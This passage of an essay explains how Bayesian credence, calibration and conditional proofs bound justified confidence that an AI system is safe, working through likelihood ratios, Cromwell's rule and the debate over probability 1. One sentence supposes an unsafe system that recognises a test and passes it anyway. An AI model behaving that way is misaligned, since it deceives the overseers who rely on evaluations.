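# Probability and proof in claims about AI safety: the Bayesian view of justified confidence

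## What a degree of belief is, and what a guarantee is

In the usual engineering sense, an AI system is safe if it will not cause certain harms under certain conditions of use. People argue that a particular system is safe in two different ways. Some gather evidence, such as test results and operating records, and conclude that the system is very probably safe. Others try to prove a theorem about it. The theory behind the first approach is Bayesian epistemology, which treats confidence as a quantity that evidence raises or lowers. The second approach uses mathematical logic, where a conclusion either follows from the assumptions or does not.

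The difference matters in practice. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to supply evidence "adequate to justify high confidence that the AI system is safe", and that experimental tests alone cannot supply it. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers disagree about how high such confidence can go and whether a proof justifies certainty.

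### Truth, frequency and confidence

Suppose someone tosses a coin, peeks at it and covers it with a hand. The coin shows heads or it shows tails, and nothing about that is a matter of degree. Coins of this sort land heads in about half of all tosses, which is a fact about a long series of tosses. And an onlooker who has not seen the coin is 50% confident that it shows heads, while the person who peeked is close to certain. The statistician David Spiegelhalter uses this covered coin in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, and asks the onlooker for "your" probability rather than "the" probability, because the randomness is over and only ignorance remains. (Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin, to show audiences that their first answer of 50–50 rested on trust.)

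Confidence about the covered coin need not be based on how often such coins land heads. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, points out that once a coin has landed, a person may have direct but inconclusive evidence about the result. Someone who glimpsed what looked like a face might reasonably be 80% confident of heads, though such coins land heads half the time.

With AI systems, truth, frequency and confidence are easier to mix up. "This system will not reveal a customer's password during its first year of use" is true or false. So is "It reveals a password in fewer than one conversation in a million", which is a statement about a frequency. An engineer may be 90% confident of either. Calling a system "90% safe" could mean that it behaves acceptably in nine conversations out of ten, which would be disastrous for passwords, or that the speaker is 90% confident that it never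 misbehaves. Using the word "probability" would not remove the ambiguity, because philosophers use it for several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes the support that evidence gives a statement, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of systems such as radium atoms.

### Credence and how evidence moves it

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Edgington argues for using such numbers on the grounds that a division into believing, disbelieving and neither is too coarse to explain what people do. Suppose two sailors both believe that there will be no storm. One is virtually certain of this and puts to sea, while the other thinks it only a little more likely than not and stays ashore. Few people's credences are precise to two decimal places, and Edgington treats the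 exact number as an idealisation that is useful as long as small differences in it don't affect anything important.

On the standard view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person's credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, should add up to 1. One argument for this rule uses bets. Suppose a person has credence 0.75 that a system is safe and 0.30 that it is unsafe. Given those credences, they ought to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the system is safe and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is unsafe. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend $105 to receive $100. The link between belief and betting is loose, since a very confident person may hate to gamble, and some Bayesians prefer to argue that credences which break the rule are less accurate than they could have been, however things turn out.

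Learning from evidence requires conditional probability, the probability of one statement on the supposition that another is true:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above zero.

The probability of A given B can be very different from the probability of B given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American mortality figures for 2000. Of the people who died that year, 57% were 75 or older, but only about 8% of people 75 or older died. Someone who mistakes one figure for the other is wrong by a factor of about seven.

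Bayes' rule connects the two directions, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the credence in a statement divided by the credence in its negation. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the credence before taking the evidence into account and the posterior is the credence after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false.

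Suppose an assessor's prior that a system is safe, in some definite sense of "safe", is 0.8. The system then passes a test that a safe system would pass with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds that the system is safe rise from 4:1 to 12:1, and the assessor's credence rises from 0.8 to 12/13, or about 0.92. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such systems, 80 are safe and 72 of those pass, while 20 are unsafe and 6 of those pass. So 72 of the 78 systems that pass, or 12/13, are safe.

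How far a pass raises the credence depends mostly on how often an unsafe system would pass. If the test is easy, or the system can recognise it as a test, an unsafe system might pass with probability 0.85. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, and a pass raises the credence only from 0.80 to 0.81. A failure on the original test would have been more informative than a pass. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, which would lower the credence from 0.80 to 0.36.

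This example gives no basis for its prior of 0.8, and Bayesians have long disagreed about where priors should come from. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further rules, such as spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. A more suspicious assessor who started at 0.2 would reach only 0.43 after the system passed the same test. The two assessors can still agree on the likelihood ratio, in which case they disagree about the system and not about the test. Evidence cannot change a prior of exactly 1, because the odds against the statement are then zero and stay zero when multiplied by any number. Whether any statement deserves such a prior is a separate dispute.

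### Calibration, and claims about what is reasonable to believe

A single credence between 0 and 1 is hard to mark right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that alone does not make the forecast wrong. A long run of forecasts can be judged by its calibration, which is how closely the stated credences match how often such statements turn out true. Rain should fall on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster says 70%. *Infinite Certainty*, an essay from the Sequences on how confident anyone can be in arithmetic, shows how demanding this standard is. If a hundred people each made ten statements with 99% confidence, good calibration would mean about ten errors among the thousand statements, and people make more than that. To claim 99.99% confidence is to claim that one could make ten thousand independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong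 about once.

Calibration is a property of a judge, measured over many judgements. It is easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A harder problem for AI safety is that a record takes time to build. If an assessor has given each of forty systems a 0.99 probability of being safe and been wrong about none, that is little evidence that 0.99 was the right number, because an assessor with a true success rate of 0.95 would have the same clean record about one time in eight.

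Calibration clarifies what kind of claim a credence supports. "This system is safe" is a claim about the system. "On the present evidence it is reasonable to be 92% confident that this system is safe" is a claim about the relation between evidence and a belief, which can be called a rationality-based claim. It involves a degree of confidence even though the system is either safe or not, just as the onlooker is 50% confident about a coin that has already landed. The claim can be correct even if the system turns out to be unsafe. It can also be incorrect when the system turns out to be safe, as when a developer is sure of success on no evidence and gets lucky. Two assessors with different evidence can reasonably hold different credences.

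Most Bayesians hold that a rational person proportions confidence to the total evidence, so a degree of belief is not a matter of taste. Spiegelhalter thinks nearly all probabilities are personal judgements, but he says that someone who is 99.9% certain they can fly off a roof would be a poor judge of probability.

### What follows from a proof

Unlike a degree of belief, the conclusion of a proof has no percentage attached. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) defines a statement as assured, relative to a consistent formal system chosen in advance, when a derivation of it in that system is available. Assurance in this sense has no degrees, because a derivation is either available or not. The definition is a good one, but someone relying on the proof wants to know about an actual machine, and has to infer facts about the machine from the derivation.

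*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as cars and drones. An abstract guarantee is a property of a mathematical model of the machine, while an operational guarantee is a property of the real machine in its real surroundings. Assumptions connect the two. If the model has the property, and the assumptions are true of the machine and its surroundings, then the machine has the property. Each assumption must be a claim that could turn out false, for instance that a sensor's error stays within a stated limit, or that road conditions resemble the data engineers used to calibrate the system.

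So a guarantee, in the sense that matters for safety, is a conditional theorem. Write A for "all the assumptions are true", C for "the proof is correct" and S for the safety property. If A and C both hold, S holds. A person who is not certain of A or of C can still get a number out of this, in three steps:

1. If S is false, then A is false or C is false. So the credence that S is false can be no higher than the credence that at least one of A and C is false.
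2. The credence that at least one of two things has gone wrong is at most the sum of the credences that each has.
3. Therefore: credence in S ≥ 1 − (credence that A is false) − (credence that C is false).

If someone has a credence of 0.05 that some assumption is false and 0.001 that the proof contains an error, their credence in safety should be at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.949.

The uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, a general result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to Patrick Suppes in 1966. Edgington proves it with a matchbox. If two broken matches, one 0.9 long and the other 0.8, lie lengthwise in a box of length 1, they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths represent the probabilities of the two premises, and the overlap is the probability that both are true.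 The proof does not require the two kinds of failure to be independent, which matters because a team that is careless about its assumptions may also be careless about its proofs.

The figure of 0.949 is a lower bound on the credence in S, because a system can still be safe if an assumption fails harmlessly or if a flawed proof has a true conclusion. If the credence that A and C both hold is exactly 0.949, and the assessor thinks the system would be safe in half of the remaining cases, the credence in S is about 0.975. It equals 0.949 only if every failure of an assumption or of the proof would make the system unsafe.

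The two subtractions also differ greatly in size in this example. Removing all doubt about the proof raises the floor from 0.949 to 0.950, while halving the doubt about the assumptions raises it to 0.974. A also usually combines several assumptions. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers, about four per paper, and found that those about sensing and perception were often vague and those about neural networks were rarely stated. Four assumptions, each with a 0.05 credence of being false, lower the floor to 0.799. Unstated assumptions belong in the sum too, although nobody will have assigned them a number.

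### Three things people call a guarantee

In ordinary speech a guarantee is a promise without conditions, and technical phrases can suggest one by accident. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, uses "provably secure" as its example. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone able to invert a certain encryption scheme could also factor large numbers, a task that cryptographers assumed, without proof, to be hard. The proof covered one way of attacking, and Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message. In the case of a 2007 digital signature scheme, the four-page proof itself contained an error, and other researchers broke the scheme two years later. In both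 cases, the label suggested more than the theorem stated once its conditions were included. Rivest's attack was a failure of A, and the signature scheme was a failure of C.

The proved conditional is the second thing, and a careless reader can overlook its condition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system against a precise requirement, as offering a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The 100% applies to the step from assumptions to conclusion and is not a credence in the conclusion. The theorem's conclusion may itself be a probability, for example that the chance of harm under the assumptions is at most 0.01. An assessor who accepts that figure on the supposition that A and C hold subtracts a further 0.01, which lowers the floor in the example to 0.939.

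Statisticians use "guarantee" in another sense, for a statement about a procedure, such as "this procedure errs in at most 5% of uses". *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) contrasts a logical implication about each individual piece of work with a statistical statement about a population. It does not rank the two on one scale, since a proof of a narrow requirement is not stronger than a statistical bound on a broad one. The error rate for a population can also differ greatly from the rate for a group within it. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) applies a method called conformal prediction to language models, which gives a set of candidate labels for each input instead of a single label. If the order of the data carries no information, the set contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, "averaged over the test distribution". Suppose a filter for dangerous requests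 errs on 41% of requests in one rare language, which make up a tenth of the traffic, and on 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 5% (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05), but 5% is the wrong credence in an error for anyone who can see which language the request is in.

Confidence intervals are the best-known case of this problem. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) uses a simple example to show why this is not by itself a 95% credence that a particular range contains the true value. The example procedure takes two measurements and reports the range of all numbers if the first is larger, and an empty range otherwise. It is right half the time, so it is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the output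 knows whether it is right. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, denied that the percentage was a probability about the particular case. The misreading persists. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology instructors, and found widespread misunderstandings in every group.

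Turning an error rate into a credence requires a prior. Suppose a safety test gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, on safe and unsafe systems alike. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favor of safety. An assessor who starts at even odds will have a credence of 0.05 that a passing system is unsafe, which matches the error rate. But if only one in ten systems of this kind is safe, the odds after a pass are 19 to 9 in favor of safety, and the credence that the system is unsafe is 0.32.

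## Whether any belief should have probability 1

Ordinary Bayesian updating can never lower a credence of exactly 1, so assigning one is a serious commitment. On the standard view, logical truths should have a credence of 1, but claims about the world should not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, argues in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, another essay from the Sequences, that nothing should. The disagreement matters for proofs of safety because anyone who relies on a proof has to decide how confident to be that its mathematics is right.

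### The standard view: certainty for logic only

On the standard view, rational credences obey the axioms of probability. Mahtani gives three in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*. No credence is below 0. A tautology, a statement true in every possible case, has credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The axioms therefore require credence 1 in the tautology "The system will leak the password or it won't", but allow any credence from 0 to 1 in "The system will leak the password".

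One argument for the axiom that tautologies have probability 1 uses bets. Suppose someone's credence in the tautology about the password is only 0.95. They should then regard 95 cents as a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if the tautology is true. If a bookmaker buys a ticket from them at that price, they must pay out $1 because the tautology is true, so they lose five cents however the system behaves. If their credence were 1.05, they would lose five cents by buying the ticket for $1.05. Only a credence of exactly 1 avoids a sure loss. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Some of them object that it exposes a practical weakness, in someone who might never meet a bookmaker, and leaves open whether anything is wrong with the person's beliefs.

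The accuracy argument measures how close a person's credences are to the truth, without involving money. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The person's Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between their credences and these numbers, so a lower score is better. A credence of 0.95 in a tautology adds 0.0025 to the score in every possible case, while a credence of 1 adds nothing.

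The same method shows what is wrong with credences that don't add up to 1. Someone with credence 0.75 that a system is safe and 0.30 that it is unsafe scores 0.25² + 0.30² = 0.1525 if the system is safe, and 0.75² + 0.70² = 1.0525 if it is unsafe. If they had held 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, they would have scored 0.15125 and 1.05125. Lower scores are better, so the second pair is more accurate in either case.

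The general theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) covers every measure of accuracy that varies smoothly and gives nobody with coherent credences a reason to expect other credences to score better. On any such measure, each set of credences that breaks the axioms has a rival that obeys them and is more accurate in every possible case, while no set that obeys the axioms has such a rival. The philosopher Ben Levinstein has found that the argument fails if the importance of being accurate about one statement can depend on which other statements are true. For example, accuracy about whether the backup controls work matters much more if the main ones fail.

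Many Bayesians add a rule to the probability axioms for claims about the world. As Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states it, one should not give an event probability 1 unless logic can show that it is true, or probability 0 unless logic can show that it is false. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Philosophers discuss almost the same rule, called regularity, under which every logically consistent statement should have a credence above 0. The term comes from Rudolf Carnap's work on regular probability functions, which give 1 only to tautologies and 0 only to contradictions (*Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*).

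Regularity also has a betting argument, though a weaker one. Someone with credence 1 that a system is safe should be willing to pay a full dollar for a ticket that pays $1 if it is safe. They cannot gain from this purchase and might lose. But the loss is not certain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether accepting such a bet is so bad. A better reason for Cromwell's rule is that Bayesian updating can never lower a credence of 1, whatever evidence comes in later.

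### How a credence of 1 blocks learning

No evidence can change a credence of exactly 1, because the odds against the statement are zero and stay zero. Suppose one assessor's credence in H, "this system is safe", is exactly 1, and another's is 0.9999. They then see evidence E, which is a million times more probable if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. The second assessor's odds on safety fall from 9,999 to 1 to about 0.01 to 1, so their credence drops to about 0.01. The first assessor's credence stays at 1. In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky quotes Rafal Smigrodski's objection to this: "I don't like the idea of not being able to change my mind, ever." If E could not happen with a safe system, the first assessor gave it a probability of 0. Calculating P(H given E) would then mean dividing by zero, so Bayes' rule gives no answer.

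Ordinary updating also produces new certainties of this kind. Conditioning on E replaces each credence with the credence given E. Since P(E given E) is 1, the probability of E itself rises from somewhere between 0 and 1 to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. An assessor who reads "pass" in a test log and conditions on the system having passed can therefore never again doubt that it passed. If a colleague later points out that someone mixed up the log files, the assessor cannot take this into account. Conditioning also breaks the rule of regularity, since the credence that the system failed is now 0 although a failure is logically possible.

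The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule that avoids this. Suppose reading the log makes the assessor 95% confident that the system passed, and changes nothing about how strongly a pass or a failure would bear on safety. Jeffrey's rule takes a weighted average:

new credence in H = P(H given pass) × 0.95 + P(H given fail) × 0.05

In the example from the previous section, an assessor who started at 0.8 would have credence 0.923 in the system's safety after a pass and 0.364 after a failure. With 95% credence in a pass, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.923 × 0.95 + 0.364 × 0.05, or about 0.895. That is a little lower than the 0.923 from ordinary conditioning, and the assessor can still revise it if the log turns out to be wrong. With 100% credence in a pass, Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer as ordinary conditioning.

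The rule takes 0.95 as an input and does not justify it. An assessor could avoid choosing a figure by conditioning on a more modest statement, "the log reads 'pass'". The assessor then needs to be certain only of having read the log correctly, which is safer, although a tired assessor can still misread a log.

### The case against any certainty

Jeffrey's rule lets a Bayesian do without certainty about the world, but logical truths still get probability 1. Yudkowsky wants to remove this exception. He does not doubt that 2 + 2 is always and exactly 4, but he thinks evidence could change his belief, and *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3* describes what that evidence would be. He would get up one morning, put two earplugs next to two others on the nightstand, and count three, although none had disappeared. He would also get three when he pictured the sum in his head and when he checked a pocket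 calculator and Google. He would then conclude that his memory of 2 + 2 = 4 was wrong, perhaps because of a neurological accident.

The story is far-fetched, but the argument doesn't require it to be likely. People come to believe that 2 + 2 = 4 by counting things, picturing the sum and finding that everyone else agrees. If these sources can justify a belief, different results from them could have justified a different belief. The man with the earplugs has gone mad and has not learned anything, but he couldn't tell that from his own point of view, and everyone has to assign credences from their own point of view.

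How high can the credence go, then? Yudkowsky answers with the test of calibration from the previous section, on which 99.99% confidence leaves room for about one error in 10,000 statements. In *Infinite Certainty* he allows that 2 + 2 = 4 might pass, because it is extremely simple and everyone quietly takes it for granted. He doubts that "53 is a prime number" would. The 10,000 statements could not all be about primes, since each would need a new method of checking, and somewhere along the way a person would slip more than once. For 99.9999% one would need a million statements, which would take about a year at one every twenty seconds, sixteen hours a day. (He puts a trillion statements at a hundred human lifetimes. At the same rate they would take about 950,000 years, which is more than ten thousand lifetimes, so the essay contains a small demonstration of its own thesis.)

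Peter de Blanc tested a friend's certainty about prime numbers in an online chat in 2006. The friend said that 7 was prime with probability 1, and agreed to pay $100 if it ever turned out not to be. He accepted the same bet on several larger primes and correctly refused it on 27 and 33. He made no mistakes up to 49, but then accepted the bet on 51, which is 3 × 17. He said afterwards that he had been awake for twenty-four hours.

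Yudkowsky's remaining argument is about the scale on which people write probabilities. On the usual scale, 0.99999 looks very close to 1. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, he recommends log odds instead, a scale that the physicist E. T. Jaynes favored. The log odds in decibels are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds.

| Credence | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 decibels |
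| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | about 9.5 decibels |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | about 20 decibels |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 40 decibels |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 to 1 | 50 decibels |
| 1 | no finite odds | infinitely many decibels |

This scale is useful because evidence adds up on it. Evidence that is ten times more probable if a statement is true than if it is false adds 10 decibels, whatever probability the person started with. The safety test from the previous section has a likelihood ratio of 3, so each pass adds about 4.8 decibels. An assessor who starts at 0.8, or 6 decibels, would need to see eight passes on independent tests like that to get beyond 0.9999. No number of passes would take them to 1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* concludes more generally that anyone who was not infinitely certain of a fact before making any observations will not become so after a finite number of them.

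That conclusion is correct, and it gives Cromwell's rule a firm basis for claims about the world. It is a weaker argument against certainty in logic, because on the standard view a rational person has credence 1 in a tautology from the start, rather than reaching it by collecting evidence. The choice of scale doesn't settle the question by itself either. On a logarithmic scale, an empty bank account is infinitely far below an account with one cent in it, yet people often empty their accounts.

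### Hume's version of the argument

David Hume made a similar case in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, book 1, part 4, section 1). He wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain and infallible, but that people make mistakes when they apply them. A mathematician does not completely trust a newly found proof, but grows more confident with each rereading and when friends approve. Merchants with long accounts arrange the books so that mistakes will show up, rather than rely on the accountant's skill at adding. Hume concluded that, in practice, even a demonstration gives us probability rather than certainty.

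He extended this to the simplest sums. Nobody claims to be certain of a very long addition. But a long addition consists of short ones, and if one shortens it a step at a time, there is no obvious point at which probability becomes certainty. He concluded that even the sum of two single numbers is only probable. The argument works against credences of exactly 1, because if each small sum had probability 1, any finite series of them would too. It does not show that the doubt about a short sum is large. If each of a thousand steps had a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance that the total is wrong would be at most one in a thousand.

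Hume then extended the argument to every belief. Suppose a person judges from their past record that a proof is 99% likely to be right. They reached that figure with the same fallible mind, so they ought to allow for a mistake in it, then for a mistake in that allowance, and so on forever. Hume thought that each correction weakens the belief a little, and that an endless series of them would leave nothing of it. He still expected people to go on believing things, because nature makes them judge just as it makes them breathe, and because they find the later corrections too much of a strain to continue.

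The regress fails for two reasons. First, an endless series of reductions need not bring confidence down to zero. For example, the product 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999, continued in the same pattern, never falls below 0.988. Second, doubt about an estimate doesn't have to lower it. Someone who thinks their reliability is 99%, but admits that it might equally well be 98.5% or 99.5%, should still be 99% confident, since that is the average. Hume's first step still holds, and it is the one that matters for proofs of safety. The doubt that remains after a fallible person or machine has checked a proof is the "credence that C is false" in the inequality of the previous section.

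### Whether probability theory can do without 0 and 1

If no belief deserves credence 1, then neither does "A or not-A", which violates the axioms of probability. Suppose someone is 0.75 confident that a system is safe and 0.24 confident that it is unsafe, and holds back 0.01 out of general humility. A bookmaker can then pay them $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the system is safe and $24 for a ticket worth $100 if it is unsafe. They collect $99 and must pay out $100, so they lose $1 whether or not the system is safe.

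Banning probability 0 is just as hard, because contradictions must have it. A contradiction cannot be true together with a claim A, and "A or a contradiction" is true exactly when A is. By the addition axiom, P(A) therefore equals P(A) plus the probability of the contradiction, so the contradiction's probability is 0. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran gives this proof in a footnote. Anyone who wants contradictions to have a positive probability has to give up the addition axiom, and with it most of the useful calculations.

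Yudkowsky acknowledges that under his proposal, theorists would have to find new derivations for theorems they proved by adding up all the possibilities to get 1. He replies that in real life the listed possibilities never add up to certainty, since a die may land on its edge or be hit by a meteor. That is a good reason not to be certain that a die will show a number from one to six, but it gives no reason to doubt that the die will either show such a number or not, because "not" covers the edge, the meteor and anything else nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky considers adding a symbol for all the possibilities he has not thought of, but admits that this would bring back certainty. He would prefer an elegant theory that never mentions certainty, but he does not supply one.

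A better reply, found in Smigrodski's remarks, is that a person could use Bayes' rule while being less than certain of the very ideas from which it follows. Engineers do something similar when they calculate with perfectly rigid beams, which do not exist. "A or not-A" would then have probability 1 in the calculation, and the person would keep some doubt about whether the calculation suits the case. This seems to describe accurately what careful people do, but the doubt is hard to write down. Doubt about "A or not-A" itself would violate the axioms. The person could instead doubt, for example, whether they have understood the sentence or whether their computer is working, but those are ordinary claims about the world, and the standard view already gives them probabilities below 1.

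### Possible events with probability 0

Infinite cases raise a different problem for both Cromwell's rule and Yudkowsky's proposal. Suppose a dart with an infinitely fine tip is equally likely to hit any point on a board. If each point had a probability of one in a billion, a billion and one points would together have a probability above 1. The same problem arises for any other positive number, so each point must have probability 0. Before the throw, then, "the dart will miss this exact point" has probability 1 for every point, yet it will turn out to be false for the point the dart hits.

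The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has no idea how biased a coin is and spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1. Their credence that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2, the length of that interval. A single point has length 0, so their credence that the coin is exactly fair is 0, and they do not seem to have made a mistake.

One response is to make the probabilities infinitesimal, which means greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this does not help. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once a second forever, and let *x* be the probability that it lands heads every time. The first toss has a one-half chance of landing heads, so *x* is half the probability that all the later tosses land heads. But the later tosses are also an endless series, starting one second later,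 so the probability that they all land heads should be *x* too. Then *x* equals half of *x*, which is possible only if *x* is 0. Defenders of infinitesimals can answer that all heads should be more probable in the later series because it has one fewer toss, but they then have to accept that the probability of endless heads depends on when someone starts counting.

Another response is to accept that some possible events have probability 0 but still rank them as more probable than impossible ones, a difference too fine for the numerical probabilities to capture. Philosophers have not agreed on how to define this ranking. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to the proposals of three leading authors. Alan Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves a theorem that suggests the trouble is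 unavoidable. He concludes that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", where a real possibility has a probability of 0, an infinitesimal one, a vague one or none at all.

Yudkowsky would not be persuaded by the example of infinitely fine darts. He points out that nobody has ever counted or measured an infinity of anything, and that we don't need much infinity in the real world. This is a fair answer for practical purposes, since real darts have blunt tips and nobody has tossed a coin forever. A testable claim about an AI system, such as that it leaks a password in fewer than one conversation in a million, also allows a margin. The infinite cases do show that "probability 1" and "cannot be false" mean different things, and that Cromwell's rule needs an exception or a restriction to finite cases, but they give no reason to be certain that a system is safe.

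### Too much doubt

Calibration counts against keeping every credence well below 1, though a reader of Yudkowsky's essays might think that prudent. A person who gives credence 0.99 to each of a thousand statements as plain as "7 is prime", and is right about all of them, has been too cautious, since at that credence about ten should have been false.

Hallquist's *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime* defends a high credence that 53 is prime, which was Yudkowsky's own example. A number that is not prime has a prime factor no greater than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so the only candidates are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none of them divides 53. Anyone can check this argument twice in under a minute. De Blanc's friend was answering quickly, so his mistake about 51 is weak evidence about how reliable a careful check of 53 would be. Hallquist still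 agrees that nobody can be 100% certain of anything.

*Advancing Certainty*, a post by komponisto on the forum LessWrong, criticizes exaggerated doubt more generally. Yudkowsky had written that he could not make a million statements with as much authority as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. komponisto thinks this image is misleading because it makes people imagine getting tired, when a probability should measure the strength of the evidence. komponisto suggests instead imagining that one programs everything one knows into a computer, which then produces a million verdicts in a few minutes. komponisto also argues that people can find out why past scientists made confident mistakes and avoid repeating them, and that anyone who thinks a calculated probability is too extreme should have a better reason than "science has been wrong before."

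Several commenters on the post pointed out that lotteries show why a fixed limit on confidence cannot be right. Suppose a $1 ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning $50 million, so it is worth about 50 cents. Someone who never assigns a probability below one in a million will value the ticket at $50 and, by that estimate, should spend their savings on tickets.

The commenters also raised the obvious difficulty, which is that people miscalculate. If someone makes a mistake in one calculation out of 100,000, can they ever be entitled to a probability below one in 100,000? They can, because a mistaken calculation does not usually mean that the opposite is true. The overall probability of an event is

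P(calculation right) × (calculated probability) + P(calculation wrong) × (probability of the event if it is wrong).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the ticket holder has misread the odds, and that the chance of winning would then be one in 10 million. This raises the total chance of winning by about 1%, which makes no practical difference. Now suppose physicists calculate a one-in-100-million chance that a new machine will cause a disaster. If there is one chance in a thousand that their argument is flawed, and the risk would then be one in a thousand, the possible flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, a hundred times the calculated risk. komponisto is right that doubt needs a reason, but an amount of doubt that barely changes the odds for a lottery ticket can account for most of the estimated risk from an unfamiliar technology.

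### Ideal reasoners and real ones

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly describing different reasoners. The axioms describe someone who assigns credence 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has discovered, an idealization philosophers call logical omniscience. Yudkowsky describes people, who have to work things out and sometimes get them wrong.

De Blanc's chat contains a good example of the gap. He asked his friend how likely it was that 81,241 is prime, and the friend said "very". But 81,241 = 137 × 593. Even philosophers who deny that arithmetic is part of logic would agree that "if the usual axioms of arithmetic hold, then 81,241 = 137 × 593" is a logical truth. So a logically omniscient reasoner who accepts those axioms has credence 0 that the number is prime. The friend was wrong because he hadn't done the divisions, not because he lacked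 evidence about the world. The divisions would have taken him several minutes, and it seems harsh to call him irrational for not doing them.

The betting argument seems to imply that someone who doubts a tautology is irrational, since a bet at his odds would lose in every possible world. Mahtani thinks this exposes a weakness in the argument. "George Orwell is Eric Blair" is also true in every possible world where the man exists, on the usual philosophical account of names, yet nobody thinks that a reader who has never heard of Blair is irrational to doubt it. A defender of the argument can choose a different set of worlds, so that it implies irrationality only for people who doubt tautologies and not for the reader. But the defender has then decided in advance who counts as rational, and the argument no longer supports that decision. Mahtani concludes that neither the betting argument nor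 the accuracy argument can justify any principle of rationality.

This may go too far. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation can see the sure loss as soon as anyone points it out, and will probably want to change something. The friend could see his loss only by factoring 81,241. The arguments are persuasive when the logic is easy but become less so as it gets harder, and proofs about software and AI systems involve hard logic.

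A commenter on *Advancing Certainty* writes that standard probability theory assumes the reasoner runs on hardware without errors, and that people know theirs makes them. Computers that check proofs make errors too. Suppose an assessor has a long proof that a control program never exceeds a speed limit, and a checking program accepts it. A logically omniscient reasoner would learn nothing about the theorem from this, because it would already know whether the theorem follows from its assumptions. The assessor learns a great deal, but should keep some credence for a bug in the checker and lower their credence in the theorem if someone finds one, which they cannot do from a credence of 1. Lindley's exemption for whatever logic can show to be true is therefore of limited use to the assessor, who has to find out what logic can show by a process that sometimes fails. To reason well about the theorem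 in the meantime, they need credences between 0 and 1 in statements that logic has already settled. The standard axioms do not allow such credences, but formal theories of reasoners without logical omniscience try to provide them.

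## Degrees of belief in mathematical statements

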